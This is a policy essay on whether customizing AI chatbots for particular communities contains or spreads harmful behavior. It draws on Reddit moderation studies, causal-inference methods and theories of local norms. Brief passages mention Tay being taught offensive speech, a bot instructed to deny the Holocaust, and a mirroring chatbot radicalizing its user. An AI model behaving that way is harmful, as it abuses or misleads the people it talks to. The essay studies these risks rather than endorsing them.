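# Does Letting Groups Customize AI Norms Contain or Spread Harmful Behavior?

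## What group customization is, and how its harm can be measured

Group customization of AI means changing how an AI system behaves for one group but not for everyone else. Companies that sell access to chatbots already permit much of this. A school can make its tutor stricter than the standard product. An online community can loosen rules that the company wrote to prevent harm, making its chatbot ruder or more willing to talk about violence. Does the resulting harm stay with the people who wanted looser rules, or does it reach others who never agreed to them?

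Suppose a comedy forum runs a chatbot on a model it rents from OpenAI. By default the model avoids abusing the people it talks to, but the forum's moderators write a few lines telling it to insult any member who posts in a weekly thread. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, gives a similar example. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse ranks low enough for the user's request to override it. Neither users nor developers can lift the limit on helping someone with a bomb. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) defend such variation partly on the ground that a comedy forum and a corporate tech-support forum need different standards. But a member can send the chatbot's insults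 to a former partner outside the forum, and the moderators of a nastier forum can copy the instructions.

The instruction to insult members is a local norm, a rule of acceptable behavior that holds in one group but not across the whole platform. The rule about bombs is a backstop, a limit imposed from above the group that local norms cannot override. This one comes from the provider, the company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. Platforms, payment firms and legislatures can also impose backstops.

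### Four ways to customize a model

How much control anyone keeps over a customized model depends heavily on how the group customized it. The comedy forum used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developer instructions rank third, followed by the user's instructions and then guidelines, which context alone can override (for example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing). OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own instructions, so the forum's system prompt counts as a developer message and outranks its members' instructions.

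A provider keeps nearly all of its control when a group customizes a model with a system prompt, because the instructions and the conversations both pass through the provider's machines. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement as protections beyond the model's own behavior. If the forum goes too far, the provider can cut it off, and the forum can undo its customization at any time by deleting a paragraph. The members are in the weakest position because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users may not know that a developer's instructions exist. They can therefore be subject to a local norm they have never read.

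A group that wants a more thorough change can pay for fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The customer uploads sample questions with the answers it wants and receives the name of a new model to call instead of the old one. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the minimum is ten examples, and improvements tend to appear with 50 to 100. The new model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect it before anyone uses it. OpenAI tests the model in categories such as violence and self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft also screens the training data, and a job fails if the data contains harmful material above a set severity.

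Such a change is also easy to undo, at least for the provider. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that customers of its hosted service cannot download a fine-tuned model but can delete it at any time. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model. A forum that fine-tuned GPT-4.1, for example, will lose its version on January 14, 2027, even if its members want to keep it. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning altogether. In May 2026 it shut out organizations that had never used the service, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027.

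Control weakens once the customization is a file that people can pass around. An adapter is a small file of extra weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) that modifies a model and can travel separately from it. The usual technique is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model contains many large tables of weights. Take one such table, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains a correction, so that the model computes with

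W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. With r set to 8, the correction needs 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends the technique to customers as faster and cheaper than the alternatives, so adapters as such do not escape a provider's control. What matters is who holds the file. If the comedy forum posts an adapter on a model host, a site where users upload and download models or adapters, the host can see the file and remove it. The host does not see what people do with the copies they have already downloaded, and removing the page leaves those copies working.

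An adapter is useful only to someone who can also run the model it modifies. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a group can retrain one and operate it on its own hardware, where no provider can read the conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible, because nobody can recall them, and notes that malicious users can remove the safeguards more easily than from closed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on the same fact to call for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone is not reliable after release. People who misuse such a model can still face legal action, and a cloud company can close the account on which it runs, but neither step deletes the model.

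Modified models are also common, and people build on one another's modifications. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted 2,688 distinct derivatives of just four small base models on Hugging Face, a large model host, in January 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on the same site went to models at least two modifications removed from an original. One group's customization can thus become another group's starting point. These figures include both ordinary and harmful changes, and they omit models kept on private machines.

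### Reddit's two levels of rules

Most of what researchers know about local norms under central rules comes from Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-created communities called subreddits. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) counts more than 100,000 active subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and write its rules. Above them, paid employees called administrators enforce a sitewide content policy and a code of conduct for moderators.

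In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique local rules from 5,225 Reddit communities, which account for more than two thirds of the site's content. Even communities with similar purposes choose different rules. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) describes how r/news and r/politics both require recent English-language articles with matching titles, but r/news decides who can post by the age and standing of their accounts, while r/politics keeps a list of approved sources. Neither community can opt out of the sitewide rules on hate speech or doxing (publishing someone's private details). *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) observes that moderators may moderate as they see fit, provided they respect the company's basic rules.

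These local norms may be set by a few people, so they shouldn't be treated as the considered choice of the whole group. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, point out that most communities have no formal procedure for keeping their moderators in check. They followed 316 subreddits that had had a public dispute involving moderation. Moderators changed a rule in 10% of the observation periods, which averaged 37 days. Changes in rules or in the moderation team were more common when members complained more, but had little if any association with how many members left. How the comedy forum's chatbot behaves likewise depends on whoever can edit its system prompt.

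Moderators can delete posts and exclude users only within their own subreddit, so an excluded user can still post everywhere else on Reddit. Administrators can act across the whole site, and *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?* (2021) lists three of their powers: hiding a user's posts from others, quarantining a subreddit, and banning a subreddit. A ban permanently closes the whole community. A quarantine lets anyone who knows the address keep using the community, but warns visitors and keeps it out of search results and recommendations. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) explains that newcomers must click through the warning to continue, and that the community's posts no longer appear in r/all, the page that gathers popular posts from across the site.

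Reddit used both measures against r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. It quarantined the forum on June 26, 2019 and banned it on June 29, 2020. The company's stated reasons, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Fortune*, were that members posted and upvoted more rule-breaking content than average, that the community antagonized other communities, and that its moderators had refused to meet basic expectations. The first and third complaints are about conduct inside the forum, and the second is about its treatment of other communities. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, Reddit had no explicit sitewide prohibition of hate speech until the day of the ban. More than 600 communities had signed an open letter asking for one, so some of the groups that enjoyed local autonomy also wanted firmer limits on it.

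OpenAI's levels of authority look much like Reddit's, with the developer in the moderator's place, but they are enforced differently. OpenAI tries to train its backstop into the model to govern every reply, though it concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Reddit's administrators mostly step in after users have broken the rules, and those users then decide where to go next.

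### Adding up the harm

A platform that bans a community will usually see less harm on its own pages, but the banned members may still cause harm elsewhere. Migration is the movement of members from a restricted community to another community or platform. Displacement is harm that reappears elsewhere because it was restricted in one place. Migration can occur without displacement if members behave better in their new home. Spillover is a change in behavior among people or in places the restriction did not target, and it can reduce or increase harm. Other communities might behave better for fear of being restricted next, or they might pick up the habits of new arrivals.

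A full account of a restriction has to cover all of these, which suggests the following sum:

total change in harm = change inside the community + change elsewhere on the platform + change on other platforms

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the last term. A community has 1,000 members, and each makes 10 harmful posts a month, all inside the community. The platform bans the community. Afterward, 300 members stop making harmful posts, 500 stay on the platform and make 2 each a month in other communities, and 200 move to another platform and make 20 each a month.

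| What members do after the ban | Members | Harmful posts a month before | Harmful posts a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 300 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Stay on the platform | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Move to another platform | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

In the sum, the change is −10,000 inside the community, +1,000 elsewhere on the platform, and +4,000 on other platforms, for a total of −5,000. Harmful posts on the platform fall by 90%, from 10,000 to 1,000, while harmful posts across all platforms fall by 50%.

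The ban in this example does real good, even though the members who moved became twice as bad. But suppose they had made 45 posts each instead of 20. They would then produce 9,000 posts on the new platform, the remaining members would add their 1,000, and the total would be back at 10,000. The ban would have achieved nothing overall, and the platform would still report a 90% fall, because its own figure does not depend in any way on what the movers do. More generally, if each member made h harmful posts before the ban, a share s stays and makes a posts each, and a share m moves and makes b posts each, then the ban reduces harm only if

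s × a + m × b < h

The break-even point for the movers is (h − s × a) / m, which here is (10 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.2 = 45. It falls quickly as more people move. If 400 members had moved and only 100 had stopped, 22.5 posts per mover would have cancelled the benefit.

The same arithmetic works for loosening a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the comedy forum's new instructions lead to 1,000 more abusive replies a month inside the forum. Members paste 100 of these into other people's conversations on the same platform, and members who used to get such material from an unrestricted model elsewhere now generate 600 fewer replies there. The total change is 1,000 + 100 − 600 = +500. Counting only the replies inside the forum would give +1,000, twice the total change.

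The sum has limits too. It treats every harmful post as equal, though a threat that reaches its target is surely worse than the same words among a few hundred people who agree with one another. Researchers can also easily leave people out. If the 200 movers win over 100 residents of the new platform, who each make 10 harmful posts a month, the overall improvement shrinks from 50% to 40%, but a researcher who tracks only the original members will miss the change. Researchers also have to decide what counts as harmful. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted words from two lists, one of about 1,300 misogynistic terms and one of 100 racist terms. When one of them read 100 flagged posts from each of two subreddits, 87 of the posts with misogynistic terms were misogynistic, and 82 of those with racist terms were racist. This check can identify false alarms, but not hateful posts that use none of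 the listed words. Other researchers use a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate of how hostile a text is, but classifiers can also flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Each term in the sum is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the restriction, and nobody can observe the second. Reddit picks communities to ban because they are unusual, whereas a proper experiment would pick them at random and compare them with the rest. Researchers therefore rely on quasi-experiments, which estimate cause and effect from an event the researchers did not assign at random.

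**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in the restricted group with the change in a similar group that the platform left alone:

effect = (restricted group after − restricted group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

If members of a banned community go from 10 harmful posts a month to 2, and comparable users elsewhere go from 10 to 9 over the same months, the estimate is (2 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −7. The subtraction removes whatever affected everybody, such as a quiet month in the news. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had there been no ban, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. In symbols close to those of *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026),

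E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | D = 0]

where Y₀(0) and Y₁(0) are a user's harmful posts before and after the date in a world without the ban, D is 1 for members of the banned community and 0 for the comparison group, and E denotes an average. Researchers can check that the groups moved together beforehand. They cannot check the assumption itself, since Y₁(0) for the banned group belongs to a world that never existed.

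The method also requires that the ban not affect the comparison group, an assumption that *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) describes as often unstated and likely to fail in many settings. Displacement can violate it. Suppose that the banned members bring their habits with them, and the comparison users rise from 10 harmful posts to 12 as a result. The estimate becomes (2 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −10 rather than −8, so the displaced harm makes the ban look better. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) explains, citing earlier work, that ignoring spillover can even make a policy look beneficial when it harms both the people it targets and the people around them. For example, if harmful posts rise by 1 in the restricted group and by 3 in the comparison group,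 the estimate is 1 − 3 = −2.

This problem could affect the Reddit research. For each quarantined subreddit, Chandrasekharan and colleagues chose as comparisons the 100 communities where the largest share of its members also posted. This is a sensible way to find similar communities, but members would also most naturally post more in these communities once their own forum became harder to reach. The researchers describe their estimate as a lower bound on the effect of a quarantine, which would be right if fear of quarantine had also improved behavior in the comparison communities. If members moved their posting there instead, the comparison would exaggerate the drop.

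**Interrupted time series** avoids the difficulty by comparing a community with its own past. The researcher fits a line to the months before the event, extends it past the event, and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. A common form is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃(t − t\*)Aₜ

where Yₜ is the number of harmful posts in period t, t\* is the date of the event, and Aₜ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The old trend is β₁, the sudden jump is β₂, and β₃ is the change in slope. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used this design as well, with 10-day periods over 180 days on each side of the quarantine. They had a good reason to include a trend, because activity had begun to decline before the quarantine, and a simple comparison of averages would have credited Reddit with a decline already under way.

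The design works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else important happened at the same time. The second condition is hard to meet for the r/The_Donald ban. On the same day, Reddit closed about 2,000 other subreddits and introduced its hate-speech rule, amid mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. A break in the series on June 29, 2020 could be due to any of these events. A forecast from past behavior may also be quite good for a month but nearly worthless after two years, so Celli and colleagues recommend forecasting methods mainly for short-term effects. They still find these methods more credible than comparisons between places when it is unclear which places are unaffected. In their example, police protection in Buenos Aires after a 1994 terrorist attack may have reduced car theft on guarded blocks but could also have pushed thieves into nearby streets.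 A researcher who forecasts each block from its own history can look for a rise in theft on the unguarded blocks without assuming that any block was unaffected.

**Synthetic control** compares the restricted community with a weighted average of unrestricted ones. The researcher looks for weights, say 60% on one community and 40% on another, that make the average reproduce the restricted community's history before the event. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The estimated effect is the gap between the restricted community and the average after the event. The method assumes that an average that matched the community before the event would have kept matching it without the event. As with difference-in-differences, displaced members who join the comparison communities will distort the estimate.

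Very large or unusual communities may also have no adequate match. In the data of Chandrasekharan and colleagues, r/The_Donald had 10.8 million posts in about a year, while its 100 comparison communities averaged roughly 554,000. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so no mixture of communities could match that volume unless the pool included one of similar size. Using posts per user instead of total posts helps with scale, but it doesn't make the comparison communities similar in other ways.

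All three designs also need data from the places where harm might move. A study of Reddit posts alone can estimate the change inside a community and perhaps elsewhere on Reddit. To estimate the change on other platforms, researchers have to find the members there, often under new names, and count what they post.

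## Why local norms might contain harm, and why they might spread it

The argument for letting groups set their own AI norms starts from the fact that people disagree and will probably go on disagreeing. In their 2024 paper on appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues argue that a society needs a way to settle conflicts, rather than shared values, to hold together. They think a common sense of which behavior suits which setting does much to settle those conflicts. On this view, a single standard for every chatbot looks like a mistake, because it would be too bland for a comedy forum and would let whoever wrote it impose their values on everyone else.

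Their alternative is structured like a tree, with a company's general model at the root. Communities and app developers adapt copies of it, and others can adapt those versions in turn. The company remains responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while each group decides what else is appropriate. Members of a forum would teach their bot by approving or disapproving of what it says, or of what other members say where it can see. Corporations would use a separate interface to influence the base model and the rules of the app market, and governments would use another to set standards.

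In this theory, any expression of approval or disapproval is a sanction, from a gentle reminder to the loss of a job. A behavior is a norm when a large group of strangers habitually sanctions people in ways that encourage it. A bot that learns from sanctions will reflect the preferences of the people who give them. Leibo and colleagues expect many members to leave this work to others, since everyone in a forum can enjoy a well-trained bot without helping to train it. They also mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that some users deliberately taught to speak offensively, and suggest testing new norms before putting them into effect. Such tests could protect a group from a few troublemakers, but would do much less for outsiders if the group running them wants an offensive bot.

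### Authority divided among many centers

The limits on each group would come from polycentric governance, in which several authorities have partial and overlapping control. The concept owes much to the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) applies it to online communities and uses storm water as an example. Federal, state, county and municipal governments can all affect how water runs in and out of a city. Similarly, a forum's moderators, an app developer, a model provider and a regulator might each control part of what a customized chatbot does. Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources also include penalties that increase gradually, which would give these authorities options between ignoring a group and closing it.

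Dividing authority doesn't settle who should act in a given case. Leibo and colleagues admit that an extremist social network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, as Gab had already done. They doubt that the base provider should always step in, because a large company might be misusing its power by stopping the group. They think the right answer will depend on the circumstances and the law, and they suggest involving niche communities and others in writing the policy. They give the provider the "fundamental" safeguards, but they leave that term, the most important one, undefined and don't say whether a rule against Holocaust denial is among these safeguards. Whether it should be depends partly on how far the denial spreads, which is an empirical question.

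The same researchers developed the proposal a year later in *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), which compares society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Each community is a patch with its own norms, and the stitches are courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. The paper recommends four design principles: give AI systems information about their setting, let communities customize them, keep updating them, and divide authority over them (polycentric governance). Communities would still have to respect "broader societal constraints". *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopts both community customization and polycentric governance. It adds that respecting people's choices does not require a system to satisfy every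 preference.

Most work on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI reflect diverse values, tries instead to make one model represent many views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three ways to do this. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its center. An "Overton pluralistic" model sets out all the reasonable answers. A "steerable" model answers from whichever perspective the user requests. A "distributional" model matches the spread of views in a population, so if 60% of residents favor the ban, 60% of its answers do too. Leibo and colleagues consider getting one model to represent many views less pressing if people can choose among many differently customized AIs.

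The two approaches overlap, because a group needs a steerable model in order to customize it. Both also require someone to set limits. Sorensen and colleagues say that developers may want to disallow some perspectives, such as hate speech, and that any such list may be subjective or arbitrary. With a single model, the developer sets the limits for everyone, whereas Leibo and colleagues would have several authorities argue over them.

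In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) propose aligning models with communities as a middle ground between one standard for everybody and a separate model for each person. They tested 17 models on material from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a model received a profile of a community and had to pick the reply its members had preferred, usually from about four options. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing, and accuracy was lower for small communities. The models included GPT-4o and Grok-4, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result helps explain why a small group would want to write its own instructions or train its own version, since a general model may not reflect what the group's members consider normal.

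### How a local norm could contain harm

Sara Kiesler and colleagues advise people who run online communities to direct unwelcome behavior to a separate place instead of just deleting it, because members resist redirection less than deletion. The comedy forum's insult thread works on the same principle. Some people enjoy trading insults and will look for somewhere to do it. If they have a thread for it, they have less reason to insult people in other threads, and moderators can be stricter in those threads without seeming to ban insults altogether.

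This arrangement works only if the other threads stay polite when someone from the insult thread visits. Two conjectures from Leibo and colleagues suggest they would. The first, norm stability, is that a population with established norms will tend to maintain them. When members disapprove of a violation, they discourage it and set a precedent for disapproving of the next one. The second, norm adoption, is that new arrivals will adopt the norms they find. A newcomer can learn them by watching a moderator rebuke someone else, or by hearing about it. Over time the newcomer starts rebuking people too.

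There is a further reason to expect people not to carry habits from one setting into another. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes a person's behavior as an answer to the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The same person's answer can change with the situation. Someone who abuses friends one evening in a thread set up for the purpose can therefore be courteous in a tech-support forum the next morning.

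Local norms might also contain harm because a group that can loosen some rules has less reason to move to a site or model with none. While the group stays, the backstops still apply. If the provider forbids the comedy forum's insults, some members may switch to an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed.

It is uncertain how many would switch. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues hope that people will join communities whose norms suit them, but worry that members with close ties will find it too hard to leave. Those ties can trap people in communities they dislike, but they also help containment, because members with friends on a platform will put up with some restrictions to stay. This advantage may disappear when a platform bans an entire group, because the friends can then leave together.

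### How the same norm could spread it

The two conjectures apply to bad norms as well as good ones. If newcomers adopt whatever norms they find, then people who join a hateful forum will learn to be hateful, and the forum will remain hateful as its founders leave. Leibo and colleagues accept that a sense of appropriateness can stabilize bad behavior, but they expect a community that fails to police harmful discrimination to attract few new users. This may be true of a general-purpose forum. In their own account, however, people sort themselves into communities they like, so a forum that advertises its hostility would also attract recruits.

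Practice inside a tolerated group may also change people. The 2024 paper retells a case from a 2022 book by Fisher, about a man accused of violence who had traded racist memes with a friend. The exchange "began as a joke", with each trying to shock the other, but within six months he had apparently come to believe what the memes expressed. Leibo and colleagues warn that a companion chatbot could play the friend's part if it mirrors its user's views. A forum's shared bot might be even more persuasive, because members can see one another applaud its replies, while someone using a private chatbot can't see what other people think. But this is one anecdote and an inference from it, and many people tell offensive jokes for years without hurting anyone.

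The 2026 version of the theory also suggests why people might carry habits into other settings. People can follow an explicit norm, such as "insult anyone who posts in this thread", by thinking about the rule when it applies. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are stored in long-term memory through experience and guide behavior automatically. A member can easily stop following an explicit rule elsewhere, but after months of practice some of the hostility may be automatic. Leibo and colleagues draw the same distinction for machines. A system prompt is an explicit norm, whereas fine-tuning instills implicit norms by changing the weights, so its effects may be harder to confine.

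Newcomers might also fail to adopt local norms if too many arrive at once. Suppose a forum has 1,000 active members who all disapprove of racial slurs, and everyone reacts to posts equally often. If 50 people who approve of slurs join, they supply about 5% of the reactions and can see that most members disagree with them. If 1,500 join, they supply 60%, and the original members now seem to be the ones breaking the norm. Members of banned subreddits took over the general forums of Voat, a rival to Reddit, in a similar way. Leibo and colleagues also assume that newcomers know which actions express disapproval and respond to them much as existing members do, but people who join to annoy them may take a rebuke as a sign of success.

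People can also take tools out of a group without taking its norms, as when a stranger copies the comedy forum's instructions to write abuse aimed at a particular victim. Schneider and colleagues want communities to be able to move governance tools between platforms and adapt them, but they concede that oppressive regimes could use such tools too. Harm might also spread through the general model. In the 2024 proposal, Leibo and colleagues suggest that what each community's bot learns could be fed back into that model through federated learning, which trains a shared model on many groups' data without collecting the data in one place. They say lessons from one setting should not necessarily apply in another, but someone would have to decide which lessons to exclude.

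### What well-connected members can do

A mathematical model shows how a small group could affect a large population if its members have many connections. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study value lock-in, which occurs when people keep old values after circumstances have changed. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that learns the person's past values and pulls the person back toward them. People also learn from their surroundings and from their neighbors in a social network. When the assistants' information is out of date, the population's average values, weighted by influence, miss the best values for current conditions by

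(α / w) × Σ cᵢδᵢ

where α is the strength of the assistants' pull, w is the rate at which people learn from their surroundings, cᵢ is person i's share of the influence in the network, and δᵢ is the distance between that person's values and the assistant's record of them.

In a group of 100 people with equal influence, each c is 0.01. If ten of them are locked in with δ = 1 and everyone else has δ = 0, the sum is 0.1. If those ten are well connected and hold half of all the influence, the sum rises to 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues likewise report that locking in 10% of the people in a random network worsened the whole network's ability to keep up by 10%, but did disproportionately more damage in a network where a few people had most of the connections.

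This model is about outdated values. Applying it to harmful norms assumes that outsiders would absorb hostility from influential people as readily as they absorb old-fashioned opinions, but many would presumably recoil. Tomašev and colleagues describe a variant in which people ignore anyone whose values differ too much from their own, and the population can then remain divided into separate clusters. In that case, a group with extreme views and few outside friends would have little effect on anyone else.

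Contact can also change both sides. In a simple version of the model, two groups live in conditions that favor opposite values, +1 and −1. If the developer's own values exert no pull on anyone, the first group settles at

w / (w + 2s)

where s is the strength of social influence between the groups. The second group settles at the same distance on the other side of zero. If s equals w, they end up at +0.33 and −0.33. Let +1 stand for abuse and −1 for courtesy, and the abusive group has become milder while the courteous group has become ruder. Whether contact reduces total harm then depends on how many people are in each group and how much damage each step toward abuse does.

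### Consent covers only the members

If every member of the comedy forum agrees to let the bot insult them, that is a good reason not to interfere, even if some later regret it. But suppose they agree to have the bot invent humiliating stories about a woman who has never joined, and they keep every story inside the forum. Their consent doesn't change what they owe her, and she may suffer if members who know her believe the stories, even though nothing has spread to another community.

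Harmful behavior can therefore stay on a group's own pages and still hurt outsiders. In the quilt paper, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a community's norms often affect people outside it. They mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that lobby for rules that bind everyone. They regard some of these claims as legitimate, and they want institutions to manage the conflicts rather than reject every norm that affects outsiders. This is reasonable when both sides can go to court or to a legislature, but it offers less to someone who doesn't know that a forum is targeting her.

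Members' consent is imperfect, partly because they may never have read the bot's instructions. The theory also holds that social life shapes what people want, so a member who welcomes abuse after six months in a forum may not have wanted it on the first day. These are reasons to give members clear information and an easy way to leave. Outsiders need a backstop because they have no vote in the group and cannot escape the harm by leaving it.

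### Five predictions

The two arguments lead to different predictions about things researchers can observe. Each prediction needs its own test, because local norms might contain harm in some respects and spread it in others.

1. **Closing a harmful group will not reduce total harm.** This follows if the group was keeping its members occupied and under some control. Members would resume the same behavior elsewhere, or do worse on a site with fewer limits. A lasting fall in harm across all the places they went would count against containment.

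2. **People will behave worse elsewhere after joining a harmful group.** The case for spread predicts a change relative to similar people who did not join. If members were already just as hostile before they joined, the group may have gathered hostile people without making them worse.

3. **Hiding a group from newcomers will reduce harm outside it.** This should happen if recruitment is an important route of spread. If fewer people join and outsiders suffer as much as before, the existing members or their tools are probably responsible.

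4. **Established communities will absorb a few arrivals but not a flood.** Small numbers should adopt local norms, while large numbers should shift the behavior of the people already there. Norm adoption would be in trouble if even a handful of arrivals made a stable community more hostile.

5. **A customized model will behave differently only where its group wants it to, and mainly that group will use it.** This is containment applied to software. Changed answers to unrelated requests would refute the first half, and widespread copying by people outside the group would refute the second. Use against people who never agreed to it would show that harm had reached outsiders even if the group kept the model to itself.

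## Harmful communities left open but isolated

A platform can isolate a harmful community without closing it, so that members keep their local norms but outsiders are less likely to come across the community. Reddit does this through quarantine. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, the administrators of one server can cut off another. Both measures come fairly close to what advocates of customization have in mind, since the group can still behave as it likes among its own members. How well isolation contains harmful behavior depends partly on what members do when they visit other communities.

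### How members behave elsewhere

Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues (2019), in *To Act or React?*, studied Reddit users who joined one of two kinds of community between January 2015 and October 2018. They labeled 118 subreddits "hateful" because users or journalists had often reported them, though Reddit had not acted against them, and another 38 "dangerous" because Reddit had banned or quarantined them. They matched each person who joined with someone who had not joined but had posted in the most similar mix of communities. They then compared the two groups month by month, using a classifier to detect offensive comments and measuring the share of each person's activity in hateful or dangerous subreddits.

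People who joined a hateful subreddit made more offensive comments in the month they joined. Their activity in dangerous subreddits also rose by nearly 500% that month and stayed high for many months. Habib and colleagues found no similar movement from dangerous subreddits to hateful ones, and they describe hateful communities as a pipeline to dangerous ones. But a 500% rise can be small in absolute terms. For example, someone who used to make one in 200 of their comments in dangerous subreddits would now make about six in 200 there.

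The researchers seem too confident in calling this strong evidence of cause and effect, because two people can post in the same mix of communities and still differ in temperament. Those who joined dangerous subreddits had already been more offensive than their matches for many months, so these communities were at least partly attracting hostile people. The hateful subreddits raise a different problem, because the changes all happened in the same month. Someone who becomes angrier after a divorce or an election might join a hateful subreddit and a dangerous one within days of each other, without one leading to the other.

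It is also unclear where the extra offensive comments appeared. Habib and colleagues describe running their classifier on every comment a user made in a month, which would include comments in the newly joined subreddit. Suppose a user makes 100 comments a month and 5% are offensive. The user then moves 20 of them to a hateful forum, where 30% of the user's comments are offensive. The new total is

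0.05 × 80 + 0.30 × 20 = 10

The user's overall rate has doubled, but the user behaves exactly as before everywhere else.

Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, measured newcomers' toxicity in a subreddit separately from their toxicity elsewhere. They picked 65 political subreddits where the share of toxic comments was stable (it varied by no more than two percentage points from month to month) and distinctive (it differed from the average for political subreddits by more than two points). They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. They compared each newcomer's first comment in the new subreddit with the same person's comments in other political subreddits during the previous month, then checked the person's comments in those other subreddits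 again a month later.

Newcomers' first comments were already close to the community's usual level of toxicity. Two of the 65 communities, one unusually polite and one unusually hostile, illustrate this. The figures are percentage-point differences in the share of toxic comments.

| Comparison | r/NeutralPolitics | r/uncensorednews |
|---|---|---|
| The subreddit against the average political subreddit | −18.0 | +14.3 |
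| Newcomers against people who did not join, in other subreddits the month before | −2.9 | +4.2 |
| Newcomers' first comment against their own comments elsewhere the month before | −13.2 | +10.4 |
| Newcomers' comments elsewhere, the month after joining against the month before | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The changes in the last row are too small to distinguish from zero. Across all 65 subreddits, for each point by which a community differed from the average, its newcomers on average already differed by 0.284 points before they joined and shifted by another 0.591 points in their first comment. Newcomers had therefore covered about seven eighths of the distance before anyone in the community could reply to them. They hardly changed during the rest of the month, and their behavior in other political subreddits did not move toward the new community's level.

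This is good evidence for the norm adoption that Leibo and colleagues conjecture. People who joined r/uncensorednews became ruder there as readily as people who joined r/NeutralPolitics became more polite. It also suggests that most people can behave badly in a nasty forum without behaving worse elsewhere online, at least for a while. So someone who joins the comedy forum's insult thread would probably still be civil in a tech-support forum the following week.

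But the study tests brief contact. It follows people for only one month, including those who posted just once. Rajadesingan and colleagues also date a person's arrival from the first post, although some people read a forum for a long time before posting. If six months of reading had already made someone more hostile everywhere, the "before" measurement would include that hostility and the comparison would not show the increase. The man in Fisher's book who apparently came to believe his own racist memes took about six months, so a study designed this way could easily miss a change like his.

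The arithmetic above is one way to reconcile the two studies. If people adopt a hateful subreddit's norms only while they are in it, their overall rate of offensive comments will still rise. The increased activity in dangerous subreddits is harder to explain this way, because it happens outside the original subreddit and gives people more occasions to be abusive, whether or not their character has changed.

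Other research on Reddit also finds that the same person behaves differently in different communities. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) reports that regular members of the most toxic political communities, including alt-right ones, were less toxic when they posted elsewhere. Regular members of left-wing and socialist communities were fairly civil in their own forums but more toxic outside them. A community with good local norms can therefore still have members who behave badly in other communities.

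Averages also hide the people who don't adapt. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) measured how often abusive accounts exceeded the usual level of toxicity in the communities they treated as home. The median account did so in 16.7% of its home communities, so even abusive users mostly stayed within local norms. But 5.8% of the accounts exceeded the usual level in every one of their home communities. A group this small would barely affect an average across all newcomers, but a few people are enough to harass someone.

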